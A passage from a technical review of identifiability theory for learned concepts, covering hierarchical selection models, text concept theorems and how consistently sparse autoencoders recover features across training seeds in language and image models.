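The version with a single visual level avoids this problem, provided that the image does not determine the caption. The formal informativeness condition also includes the text level, but a discrete caption cannot be an input to a smooth invertible function, so the condition makes sense only for the visual levels. With that reading, the dog example is consistent, and the proof identifies its three concepts from the captions. It does not follow that the argument can be repeated down the hierarchy.

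Weakening the informativeness condition might let the theorem cover the lower levels. An image could then determine a face almost exactly, while the parts still allowed a little variation. But the proof starts from an exact, invertible map between the true and learned concepts, which would no longer exist. The multi-level result would need a new proof that small departures from the conditions cause only small errors.

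### If the conditions hold only approximately

Kong and colleagues accept that their assumptions may not hold in every case. They cite encouraging results on approximate identifiability, which they think suggest that good representations can be learned even if the minimality conditions are only roughly met. But those results, from Buchholz and Schölkopf's *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024), concern a different problem.

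Buchholz and Schölkopf study independent, non-Gaussian latents and a generator that is close to a local isometry, meaning a function that preserves small distances. Under an exact local isometry, equally small steps in any direction of the latent space change the image by equal amounts, and earlier work had shown that the latents are then identifiable up to order and sign. Let Θ measure how far the generator departs from this on average. They prove that, when Θ is small enough, a suitable learner achieves

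MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ²

where MCC is again the mean correlation coefficient, and the constant C does not depend on the generator. Halving the departure thus cuts the guaranteed shortfall from a perfect score to a quarter.

The proof uses a theorem from the mathematics of elastic materials. By this theorem, if a deformation is close to some rotation at every point, it is close to a single rotation overall. The latents are therefore mixed almost linearly, and standard independent component analysis can almost undo the mixing.

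This argument doesn't use sparse graphs, captions or hierarchies. It requires independent latents, whereas selection makes concepts dependent. Buchholz and Schölkopf leave the case of approximately independent latents open. They also assume that the learner knows the data distribution exactly, and the learner must find the model closest to a local isometry among all those that fit, which is a hard optimisation problem. Their theorem shows that an identifiability result can hold despite small errors, but it doesn't show that the result for selection models does.

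The same work also explains why some identifiability theorems are brittle. These theorems restrict the generator to a class of functions, such as piecewise linear ones, that can approximate any continuous generator arbitrarily closely. A false solution outside the class therefore has close approximations inside it, which are hard to distinguish from the true solution using data.

Buchholz and Schölkopf demonstrated this with two Gaussian latents and a piecewise linear generator that rotated points by an angle depending on their distance from the centre. In theory, these latents are identifiable up to a linear map. But when they trained a variational autoencoder starting from the true solution, it moved away to a plain rotation of the data, because the bias towards simple functions outweighed the weak evidence for the true one.

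Sparse connectivity seems to have a related problem, because real influences vary in strength but even the weakest one counts as an arrow. Suppose the muzzle has a very slight effect on A, the ears on B and the fur on C. Each caption variable now has the parent set {1,2,3}, so every intersection contains all three concepts and the theorem no longer guarantees that any of them can be separated. A learner that ignored weak connections might still come close to the right concepts. Proving this would require showing how weak those connections must be, and Kong and colleagues leave broader kinds of misspecification to future work.

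Variability can also be weak. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) derives bounds on the amount of data needed to identify latents. The bounds hold only when Δ, a measure of diversity, is greater than zero, because the latents are not identifiable otherwise. This analysis covers independent latents on a single level. In a hierarchy, each level would also inherit the errors of the level above. If the learned variable for the eyes also contained some information about the mouth, changing it would affect the parts of both, so its group at the next level would consist of both sets of parts. Intersections that should isolate a single part of the eye could then include parts of the mouth.

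## Does the argument carry over to text?

The theorem for images relies on slopes, such as how quickly a probability changes as an ear gets floppier. Tokens have no slopes, because nothing lies halfway between "dog" and "dogs". Kong and colleagues therefore give a separate theorem for text, Theorem B.2, in the appendix to the first version of their paper (December 2025). The arrows still run from parts to wholes, with the tokens at the bottom, but minimality now means that each concept has as few states as possible.

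### Five conditions on textual concepts

The true model must meet five conditions for every concept S:

- Natural selection: if the parts of S occurred in random combinations, S would take some values that it never takes in real text.
- Bottlenecks: S has fewer states than its parts have joint states.
- Minimal supports: P(D ∖ Pa(S) | S = s), the distribution of the tokens outside S's parts, is different for every state s. The comparison holds fixed any parts that S shares with other concepts.
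- No twins: no two concepts have exactly the same parents and children.
- Maximality: splitting any concept into smaller ones would either break the Markov condition or create twins.

Under the theorem, the concepts at every level are component-wise identifiable if the learned model meets the minimal supports condition and generates the same distribution of text as the true model. For discrete concepts, this means each learned concept matches one true concept, though its states may be named differently.

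### Merging states that predict the same text

Suppose a text contains "dog" or "dogs" followed by "barks" or "bark", and the only other thing that varies is whether the writer makes a grammatical mistake later. The two tokens have four joint states.

| First token | Second token | Joint state | Chance of a later mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | barks | (0,0) | 10% |
| dogs | bark | (1,1) | 10% |
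| dog | bark | (0,1) | 60% |
| dogs | barks | (1,0) | 60% |

The states (0,0) and (1,1) give the same predictions for the rest of the text, and so do (0,1) and (1,0). The learner therefore merges each pair, leaving a concept with two states, which we might call "careful" and "careless".

To prove that this merging recovers the true concept, Kong and colleagues rule out two kinds of error. If the true concept separated "dog barks" from "dogs bark", two of its states would predict the same text, which violates minimal supports. If it put "dog barks" and "dog bark" in one state, the tokens would still carry information about later mistakes once that state was known, which would contradict the graph. The proof then treats the recovered concepts as new tokens and merges their joint states to find the next level. It therefore works upwards from the tokens, while the proof for images works downwards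 from the captions.

Repeating the step is less of a problem for text than for images, where the variability condition fails if the parts determine the whole. The text theorem relies only on comparing how different states predict the rest of the text, so a concept can be an exact function of its parts.

The example does not meet the natural selection condition, because both "careful" and "careless" texts occur. To meet it, the example would need a third state, such as "gibberish", that random tokens can produce but real writers never do. The merging step does not use this condition.

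A more serious difficulty is that merging requires exactly equal predictions. In real text, "dog barks" makes a later "it" more likely and "dogs bark" makes a later "they" more likely, so the two would not merge. Allowing small differences makes the result ambiguous. Suppose three phrases give a 10%, 13% and 16% chance of a later mistake, and the learner can merge phrases whose chances differ by up to four points. The second phrase can then merge with either of the others, but the first and third cannot merge with each other. The theorem also assumes fixed arrows from particular tokens to particular concepts, but a subject and its verb can appear almost anywhere in a sentence.

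The theorem's conditions on the learned model are also too weak. Suppose the true concept is a tone with four states: formal and warm, formal and cold, casual and warm, and casual and cold. A learned model could replace it with two concepts, formality and warmth, each connected to everything the original was connected to. This model can generate the same text and satisfy minimal supports, yet neither of its concepts matches the true one. Counting states does not rule it out, since each new concept has only two. To rule it out, the learned model must also satisfy the no-twins condition. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, which restates the theorem for the reasoning of language models, applies its revised conditions to both the true and the learned model. But if formality and warmth really are separate and have the same connections, the theorem gives no way to distinguish them.

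### Few active features are not few states

Kong and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders approximate the minimality condition, and they write of "enforcing sparsity/compression via SAEs" as if sparsity and compression were the same. Sparsity limits how many features are active at once, but the theorem limits how many states a concept has. A dictionary of 100 features with exactly two active has 4,950 possible activation patterns. A dictionary of 12 features that switch on and off independently has only 4,096, although about six are active on average. The sparser code therefore has more states, even before counting the different strengths at which a feature can be active.

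In the grammar example, an autoencoder could have one feature for each of the four word pairs. Only one feature would be active at a time, which is the sparsest possible code, but no states would have merged. Training doesn't favor merging them either, because the autoencoder has to reconstruct the language model's activations. It must therefore preserve any difference between "dog barks" and "dogs bark" that the activations contain, even if that difference doesn't affect the rest of the text.

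An information bottleneck is closer to what the theorem describes. It penalises a latent variable for keeping information about the past and rewards it for predicting the future. According to *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), such a penalty allows the best possible token prediction only if the latent keeps everything about the past that affects the next token's probabilities. It may drop the rest.

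This criterion still differs from Kong and colleagues' because it considers only the next token. Two passages may give the same probabilities for the next token even though only one contains an open bracket that the writer must close later. A learner that used only the next token would merge the two passages, while one that used all the text that follows would distinguish them.

### The experiment with Gemma

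To test the theory on a language model, Kong and colleagues used published sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, and a collection of texts called pile-10k. They removed the padding and cut each text into three consecutive segments. They then read each segment at a different layer of the model:

| Segment | Layer | Assumed level of concept |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | Low |
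| Second | 19 | Middle |
| Third | 20 | High |

Finally, they ran the PC algorithm on the features from all three segments to connect them in a graph.

The highest feature in the graph they describe is a "yell mode", which responds to capitalised words with a strong tone. It is linked to a middle feature for importance or intensity, and they say the three features below that capture aspects of importance. The labels are not entirely consistent, since the figure's caption says that one of these three, feature 304, represents entities mentioned throughout the text.

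Position and layer change together, so the experiment cannot show which makes a feature more abstract, or whether either does. Reading every segment at every layer would separate their effects. The three layers are also adjacent, and each layer of such a model adds to the output of the one before, so they share much of their information.

The assumed levels do not fit the theory well either. In the theorem, a concept is a function of its parts, so the parts of a shouting tone should be the capitalised words that express it. In the experiment, the supposed parts come from the first third of the text and the whole from the last third. A writer who shouts at the beginning probably also shouts at the end, which would link the features even if neither were part of the other. The writer's mood would then be a hidden common cause, and the PC algorithm assumes there are none.

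The PC algorithm can also miss concepts that the theorem would identify. If the four word pairs in the grammar example are equally common, the chance of a later mistake is 35% after either "dog" or "dogs", and the second token is just as uninformative by itself. The algorithm starts by testing variables in pairs, so it would remove the links from both tokens to the later mistake, and even their links to a feature that perfectly tracked "careful" and "careless".

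The evidence consists of a few example graphs. Kong and colleagues did not count states, check whether merged states predict the same text, or measure how often the graphs are right. The later version of the paper omits the text theorem and the Gemma experiment from both the main text and the appendix, without explanation.

### Separating the steps of a solution

Lingjing Kong returned to the discrete theory with different coauthors in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026). Here the concepts are the skills a model uses to solve a problem and the "routing mechanisms" that determine which earlier results each step uses. One of the revised conditions requires different choices to produce different text. For example, after 2(x + 3) = 14, the next line is x + 3 = 7 if the solver divides first and 2x + 6 = 14 if the solver expands the bracket first.

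The theory also shows how worked examples can fail to reveal the separate skills. Suppose the examples for every problem include only some valid solutions, and those solutions have a total probability of 60% under the true process. A process that produces only those solutions would yield the same examples, although its distribution differs from the true one by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 2. If two skills appear separately only in the missing solutions, the examples cannot show that they are separate.

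The researchers tested this with problems that combine 24 ways of transforming a string of characters. After training on worked solutions to three-step problems, a model solved 4.8% of unfamiliar four-step problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised this to 14.8% when the model practised single steps and to 42.6% when it practised three-step problems. This is good evidence that practice on combinations helps a model recombine skills. But the experiment measured answers rather than internal variables, so it does not show that the model has one latent concept for each skill.

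### What next-token prediction can identify

Theorem B.2 concerns the distribution of text and assumes that the learned model is itself a selection hierarchy. A language model has no such structure built in, so a guarantee about its activations needs a different argument.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete concepts c generate both the context x and the next token y. The concepts may influence one another in any pattern without loops, and the text need not reveal them completely. Their theorem states that the model's representation f(x) is then approximately

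f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The bracketed list contains the log-probability of every possible combination of concept values given the context, and A and b are fixed. A diversity condition requires enough tokens with sufficiently different output weights. These tokens must also provide similar evidence about the concepts, which creates a problem.

Part of that requirement is a "coverage" condition, by which log p(c | x, yᵢ) and log p(c | x, y₀) differ by at most δ for any of these tokens yᵢ and a reference token y₀. By Bayes' rule, this difference equals

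log [p(yᵢ | c)/p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(yᵢ | x)/p(y₀ | x)]

The first term does not depend on the context, so if the whole expression stays within δ of zero, the log-odds between the two tokens can vary by at most 2δ between contexts. The approximation is supposed to become accurate as δ approaches zero, but then the odds would be the same in every context. Since the diversity condition makes those odds determine the representation, f(x) would hardly depend on the context unless the tokens' output weights were almost indistinguishable. The conditions are therefore too strong for a useful language model, even if the linear formula describes real ones well.

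Experiments give the formula some support. Liu and colleagues compared the weights of a linear classifier for each of 27 two-valued concepts with the direction in which changing that concept moves the representation. In Llama and Pythia models, each classifier aligned with its own concept's direction and much less with the others. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the directions and classifiers came from the same text pairs. The researchers also looked for the sparse autoencoder feature that best matched each concept in Pythia. Even these features tracked the concepts imperfectly, with an average correlation below 0.8 for all four kinds of autoencoder.

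With 27 two-valued concepts, the formula mixes the log-probabilities of about 134 million combinations. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reduces these to 54 log-probabilities, two for each concept, by assuming that the context almost completely determines every concept. That assumption is plausible for the language a long passage is written in, but less so for the writer's intentions. Both results leave the concepts mixed because the matrix A remains unknown.

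*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate the concepts, but it starts from the activations of a trained model rather than from next-token prediction. It assumes that the activations at each token are a linear function of continuous concepts, and that each concept is a weighted sum of other concepts at the same token, concepts at earlier tokens, and independent noise. The links must be sparse enough that no concept has a neighbour linked to all of that concept's other neighbours, which rules out concepts linked to only one other. With enough variability, a model that fits perfectly with the fewest links then recovers each concept up to order and scale.

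| Result | What the learner must match | Key assumption about concepts | What it claims to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, Theorem B.2 | The distribution of whole texts | Different states predict different text | Each concept, up to the names of its states |
| Liu and colleagues | Next-token probabilities | Chosen tokens say similar things about them | A linear mixture of log-probabilities for all combinations |
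| *Concept Component Analysis* | Next-token probabilities | The context nearly determines them | A linear mixture of log-probabilities for single concepts |
| Song and colleagues | Activations across a text | Linear, sparse links | Each concept, up to order and scale |

Song and colleagues' method comes closest to providing a usable guarantee for the concepts inside a language model. It favors solutions with few links, which is a form of causal minimality. Its main drawback is that it requires a linear, invertible map between concepts and activations, so there can be no more concepts than activations. With sparse shift autoencoders, this limit applies only to the concepts that vary between texts.

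## Do sparse autoencoders recover the same features each time?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has several times as many features as the model's activations have dimensions, so it can represent more concepts than there are dimensions. Kong and colleagues use SAEs to extract concepts from trained generators, but their theorems do not cover SAE training. A simple check is to train an SAE twice on the same activations. If the two runs learn different features, they cannot both have found the true concepts.

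### What the training rewards

The most common type, the TopK SAE, turns a list of activations x into a code z and then into a reconstruction x̂:

z = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix W gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the dictionary D is a feature's direction in activation space, with length 1, and b is a learned offset. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses 768 activations, 4,096 features and k = 40 for the small language model Pythia-160M. Training starts from random numbers that depend on a seed, then repeatedly adjusts W, D and b on batches of activations to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². An extra term revives features that have stopped activating. An older type of SAE penalises the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 penalty) instead of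 fixing k.

This procedure does not reward a feature for matching a concept. For example, the activation (1.4, 1.4) equals 1.4 times the direction (1, 0) plus 1.4 times the direction (0, 1), but it also equals the sum of the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Both descriptions use two features and have zero error, so the error does not distinguish between them.

A feature can be easy to interpret and still may not reappear in a second SAE. Researchers often have a language model write a description of each feature, then score the description from 0 to 1 by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations that scored 0.87, but its closest counterpart in a second SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Gerasimov,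 Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, obtained high scores from an untrained GPT-2 with random weights.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order but different seeds. An SAE's features have no natural order, so they matched features across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched encoder or decoder vectors, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features were shared. When they compared nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

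Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), including Lingjing Kong, reported a more favourable result in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. With TopK SAEs, the similarity averaged about 0.80 over all matched pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each feature, they measured how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar one.

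| Experiment | Features in dictionary | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share of features matched in both encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder similarity of matched pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average share of other runs with a similar decoder direction | 75% |

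An average similarity of 0.80 could come from 60% perfect matches and 40% with a similarity of 0.5, so it does not mean that 80% of features match. But the favourable result is not just an effect of the measure, since about 83% of the pairs in Song and colleagues' study had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, which Paulo and Belrose found increases overlap, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features.

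Even the 0.7 threshold is lenient. It allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees, so the rotated disc variable that mixed size and brightness equally would count as a match for size. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.04, so a match is strong evidence that two features are related, but much weaker evidence that they represent the same concept.

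Results differ on which type of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, but Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite, as did Paulo and Belrose. One likely reason is that many features in Song and colleagues' L1 SAE were hardly ever active, which lowered its average consistency.

Studies agree more about the effect of frequency. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. The low similarity of rare features is a concern for anyone looking for rare but important concepts. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds.

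Cosine similarity compares the directions of two features, not their effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also tests whether removing either feature of a matched pair changes the output in the same way. In the vision model DINOv2, more pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6.

### Where the unstable features come from

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their main experiment, 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

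The researchers suspected that different runs found different axes within the same region of activation space. To test whether this could produce unstable features, they built artificial 32-dimensional data from 100 known features, 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Across seeds, the 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A few directions are enough to reconstruct anything in a plane, so training does little to favor the true 20. This resembles block identifiability, where a learner recovers a group of concepts but may mix the concepts within it.

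The evidence from GPT-2 supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. The space spanned by the unstable features in one run accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. A simple classifier trained on one SAE could also identify the unstable features of another almost as well as those of the SAE it was trained on. But by the researchers' measure, the effective dimension of this shared space is about 60% of the dimension of the activation space, so finding it again is much less informative than finding the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may produce some of the unstable features.

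They also combined features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and rebuilt the activations almost as well. The drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one.

### Does more training data help?

More data makes features more reproducible, long after it has stopped improving the reconstruction much. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the 500-million-token result at the smallest budget. The share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's matching test was not:

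| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | L1 SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a variant that fixes the average number of active features across inputs instead of the number for each input. These figures may overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random numbers.

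*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared SAEs trained with different seeds, using a stricter threshold of 0.9. The overlap rose with training but was still only about 20% after 200 million activations. Match rates therefore depend partly on how long the SAEs trained, so figures from different experiments are hard to compare.

Training for longer doesn't seem to remove the problem either. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually agree with one trained on all of it, but they assume that the best solution is unique and that training finds it, and more data can't ensure either.

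### Allowing too few active features

The number of active features k also affects which concepts an SAE learns. Researchers usually treat the choice of k as a trade-off, because fewer active features are easier to interpret but more give a better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that k has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong k mixes concepts.

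A small example shows how training can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Among inputs that contain at least one concept, 20% contain only the first, 40% only the second, and 40% both, always at strength 1. An SAE with k = 1 can use only one feature per input. With the true directions, it reconstructs single-concept inputs perfectly but misses one concept whenever both are present, so its average squared error on these inputs is 0.40. If the first direction turns about 38 degrees towards the second, the error falls to about 0.09, because the mixed feature is less accurate when the first concept appears alone but much more accurate when both appear.

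Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data with 50 known concepts, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to five active features had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. They also prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary is not a local optimum, so training that starts from it moves away. The SAE then mixes concepts, with a positive sign if they tend to occur together and a negative sign if they tend to exclude each other. If the limit is too high, the SAE also mixes concepts but still learns many of them correctly.

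Comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at the same low k would therefore lead to rejecting a perfect dictionary. The researchers propose instead checking the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary features. Mixed features share components, which makes them more similar to one another. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct k. In language models, the curve sometimes has a wide flat bottom, so the check is better at ruling out values of k that are clearly too low than at finding the best one.

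For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it indicated about 200 active features. SAEs with about that many were also best at detecting labelled concepts from a few features. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active features.

### The same dictionary can give different codes

Most of these comparisons concern the dictionary, but an analyst who uses an SAE to interpret a text relies on the code, the list of active features. Nelson and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 states that some dictionaries allow two continuous encoders to reach the same accuracy while activating different features. Their construction uses four directions in a plane, like the example with (1.4, 1.4). Two SAEs could both learn all four directions and still represent the activation (1.4, 1.4) with entirely different features.

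The features in the theorem's dictionary all lie in a space with only k dimensions. A few active features can rebuild anything in that space, so sparsity rules out very little. This proves that a stable dictionary is not enough by itself, but not that trained dictionaries have this problem.

Classical research on sparse coding gives conditions that rule this out. Song and colleagues use the spark condition, which requires that two different codes with at most k active features never give the same reconstruction. Under this condition, perfectly reconstructing enough varied data determines both the dictionary and the codes up to order and scale. In the theorem they cite, the number of examples needed for 16,384 features with 64 active would have more than 360 digits. For their artificial test, which had 16 features with three active, the number is 940,800, yet TopK SAEs recovered the dictionary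 almost perfectly from 50,000 examples. This makes the theorem a poor guide to how much data an SAE needs.

Nelson and colleagues start from a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This property means that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sparse code. Suppose two codes with k active features give the same reconstruction. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and D maps it to zero. If the property holds for 2k entries with δ below 1, the difference must be zero, so the codes are identical. In the plane example, the difference is (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1). Its squared length is 5.92 but its reconstruction is zero, so the property fails.

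Nobody can check this property for a large dictionary. With 4,096 features and 40 active, there are more than 10⁹⁶ combinations. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data, namely the features active in either of two randomly chosen inputs. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property, and measure departures from it with

R(S) = tr(G²)/|S| − 1

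where S is such a set of features and G is the table of cosine similarities between them. Because every feature has length 1, R is the sum of a feature's squared similarities to the others in the set, averaged over the features. It is 0 if they are all perpendicular and about 1.46 for the four directions in the plane. To save computation, the researchers estimate it from the 2k highest-scoring features for a single input instead of comparing pairs of inputs.

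Their main theorem applies to two SAEs that meet this condition and reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most ε. The two SAEs' dictionaries and codes then match up to order and sign, apart from differences that shrink to zero as ε does. The data must also be varied enough that, for any two features, some inputs activate one without the other, and the strengths of active features must vary continuously. Sparse shift autoencoders needed similar variety in pairs of texts. While checking the proof in the formal language Lean, the researchers found that their original version of the second requirement was too weak and replaced it.

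### Does the identifiable SAE work better?

Nelson and colleagues change the TopK SAE in three ways:

- Features may have negative strengths, and the SAE keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values. An ordinary TopK SAE often needs two opposite features for one concept.
- Training adds a penalty on R, which discourages similar features from being active together.
- The encoder revises its code over five steps instead of computing it once, because choosing the right sparse code is too hard for a single linear step.

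They call the version with the first two changes iSAE and the version with all three iSAE-ME. They measured how well two codes agree by matching the two dictionaries, then dividing the number of features active in both codes by the number active in either. A score of 0.40 means about 23 of the 40 active features are the same. The table also includes an SAE with only the first change.

| | Error, artificial | Code overlap, artificial | Error, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia | Error, DINOv2 | Code overlap, DINOv2 |
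|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.52 |
| Negative strengths only | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.235 | 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.237 | 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.191 | 0.36 |

On the artificial data, the full method was almost perfectly stable. That test favors it, because the true concepts had negative values half the time and an ordinary TopK SAE had too few features to represent each concept twice. On a harder set of artificial concepts, some with similar directions, the full method's overlap was 0.87.

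No version improved both stability and reconstruction on real activations. The full method had the lowest error for both Pythia and DINOv2, but less code overlap than the ordinary TopK SAE. The simplest change, allowing negative strengths, gave the most stable codes for Pythia but a slightly higher error. However, the full method's codes for Pythia differed less in strength between runs than those of the TopK SAE.

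The penalty did make the dictionaries better suited to sparse coding. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a standard search algorithm, the code overlap on Pythia was 0.47 with the penalty and 0.40 without it. They suspect the remaining instability comes mainly from training failing to find the best solution. The theorem's guarantee also becomes exact only as the error approaches zero, and the errors on real activations are far from zero. With activations scaled to length 1, even the best squared error on Pythia was about 0.15.

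### A stable feature can still be wrong

Nelson and colleagues treat stability across runs as a prerequisite for finding the true concepts. If every run recovered exactly the true dictionary, all the runs would agree. But an SAE with more features than there are true concepts can recover every concept and still differ from other runs in its extra features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data with 80 true ones. The best-matching features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, while the similarity between whole dictionaries from different runs was only 0.77. Some features can therefore be correct even when overall agreement is low, although those features should reappear in every run.

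High agreement between runs does not show that a feature is correct. In the calculation with k = 1, the mixed dictionary alone has the lowest error, so every run that trains successfully will learn the same mixed feature. That feature would even be counted as a match for the first concept, because the 38-degree angle between them gives a cosine similarity of 0.79.

The most stable setting can also be the wrong one. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, 62% of features were stable with k = 32 but only 50% with k = 80. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that features often mix concepts when k is as low as 32, so choosing k for stability alone could produce features that are reproducible but wrong. A better check is to set k first, using labelled concepts or the similarity between features, and then compare seeds.

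Testing whether an SAE's features are true requires something from outside the SAE, such as labels, known concepts in artificial data or experiments on the model. In one such test on Pythia, Nelson and colleagues' four types of SAE detected labelled concepts with nearly equal accuracy (0.906 to 0.909), although their stability differed greatly.

### Why use them anyway?

An unstable dictionary can still be a good source of ideas. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, distinguish between acting on a concept the researcher has already chosen and discovering one the researcher could not have named in advance. Simpler methods are often better for acting on a chosen concept. In one evaluation they describe, which covered 113 detection tasks, classifiers using SAE features did not beat classifiers using the model's activations directly.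 SAE steering has also disappointed in some comparisons with simple prompting.

Classifiers and prompts are weaker tools for discovery because they need a concept to start from, whereas an SAE can supply a long list of candidates. Peng and colleagues give the example of asking which concepts predict whether people will click on a news headline. If a feature for surprise predicts clicks, a researcher can label new headlines for surprise and test the idea without the SAE. The result of that test does not depend on whether an SAE trained with another seed would have found the same feature.

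Instability matters more when researchers draw conclusions from a feature's absence. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features so they can verify, for example, that it will never lie. Many features that appeared in only one of their runs were interpretable, so any single run probably misses concepts that another would find. Finding no deception feature in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent deception. Training SAEs with several seeds would reduce the risk of missing a concept, but their results suggest that each new SAE would add features that the others lack.

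## What happens when the method is applied to real image generators?

Kong and colleagues tried their method mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model from 2022. They trained a separate TopK SAE at each of three noise levels, then used a causal-discovery algorithm to connect the features of the three SAEs in a graph. Some of this graph looks like a hierarchy of wholes and parts, such as a cat's face and its eyes and mouth.

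### From activations to a concept graph

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the SAEs. The researchers generate images from prompts in LAION-COCO, a large collection of captions, and train one SAE on the network's activations at timestep 899, one at 500 and one at 100. Each SAE has 5,120 features, of which ten can be active at any position in the image (K = 10).
2. Record the main features. For each of 10,000 images, they list the ten features of each SAE with the highest average activation. Each image then becomes a row of ones and zeros, where a one means that the feature is on the list.
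3. Connect the features. They run the PC algorithm on these rows to find links between features at different noise levels.
4. Label the features. To find the features for a concept, they generate images from prompts about it and look for features that are consistently among the most active. They then follow the graph to neighbouring features and check heatmaps, which show where in the image each feature is active.

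The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a graph that connects every pair of variables. It removes the edge between any two variables that are independent, then repeats the test on the remaining pairs while holding one other variable fixed, then two, and so on. For example, it would remove an edge between rain and accidents if the two were independent given the state of the road. It then looks for colliders. Suppose X and Z are each connected to Y but not to each other. If the algorithm found X and Z independent without holding Y fixed, Y must be their common effect, so it points both arrows at Y. Some other arrows follow from these, and the remaining edges stay undirected.

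In the graph for a cat, feature 3556 at timestep 899 covers the entire face. At timestep 500, feature 3044 covers the centre of the face and feature 1026 the upper part. At timestep 100, one feature is active on the eyes and another on the mouth. Feature 1026 also appears in the graph for a panda, which is encouraging because the theorem's sparse connectivity condition requires wholes to share parts in different combinations. But Kong and colleagues show only a few example graphs, too few to tell whether each part has a distinctive set of wholes.

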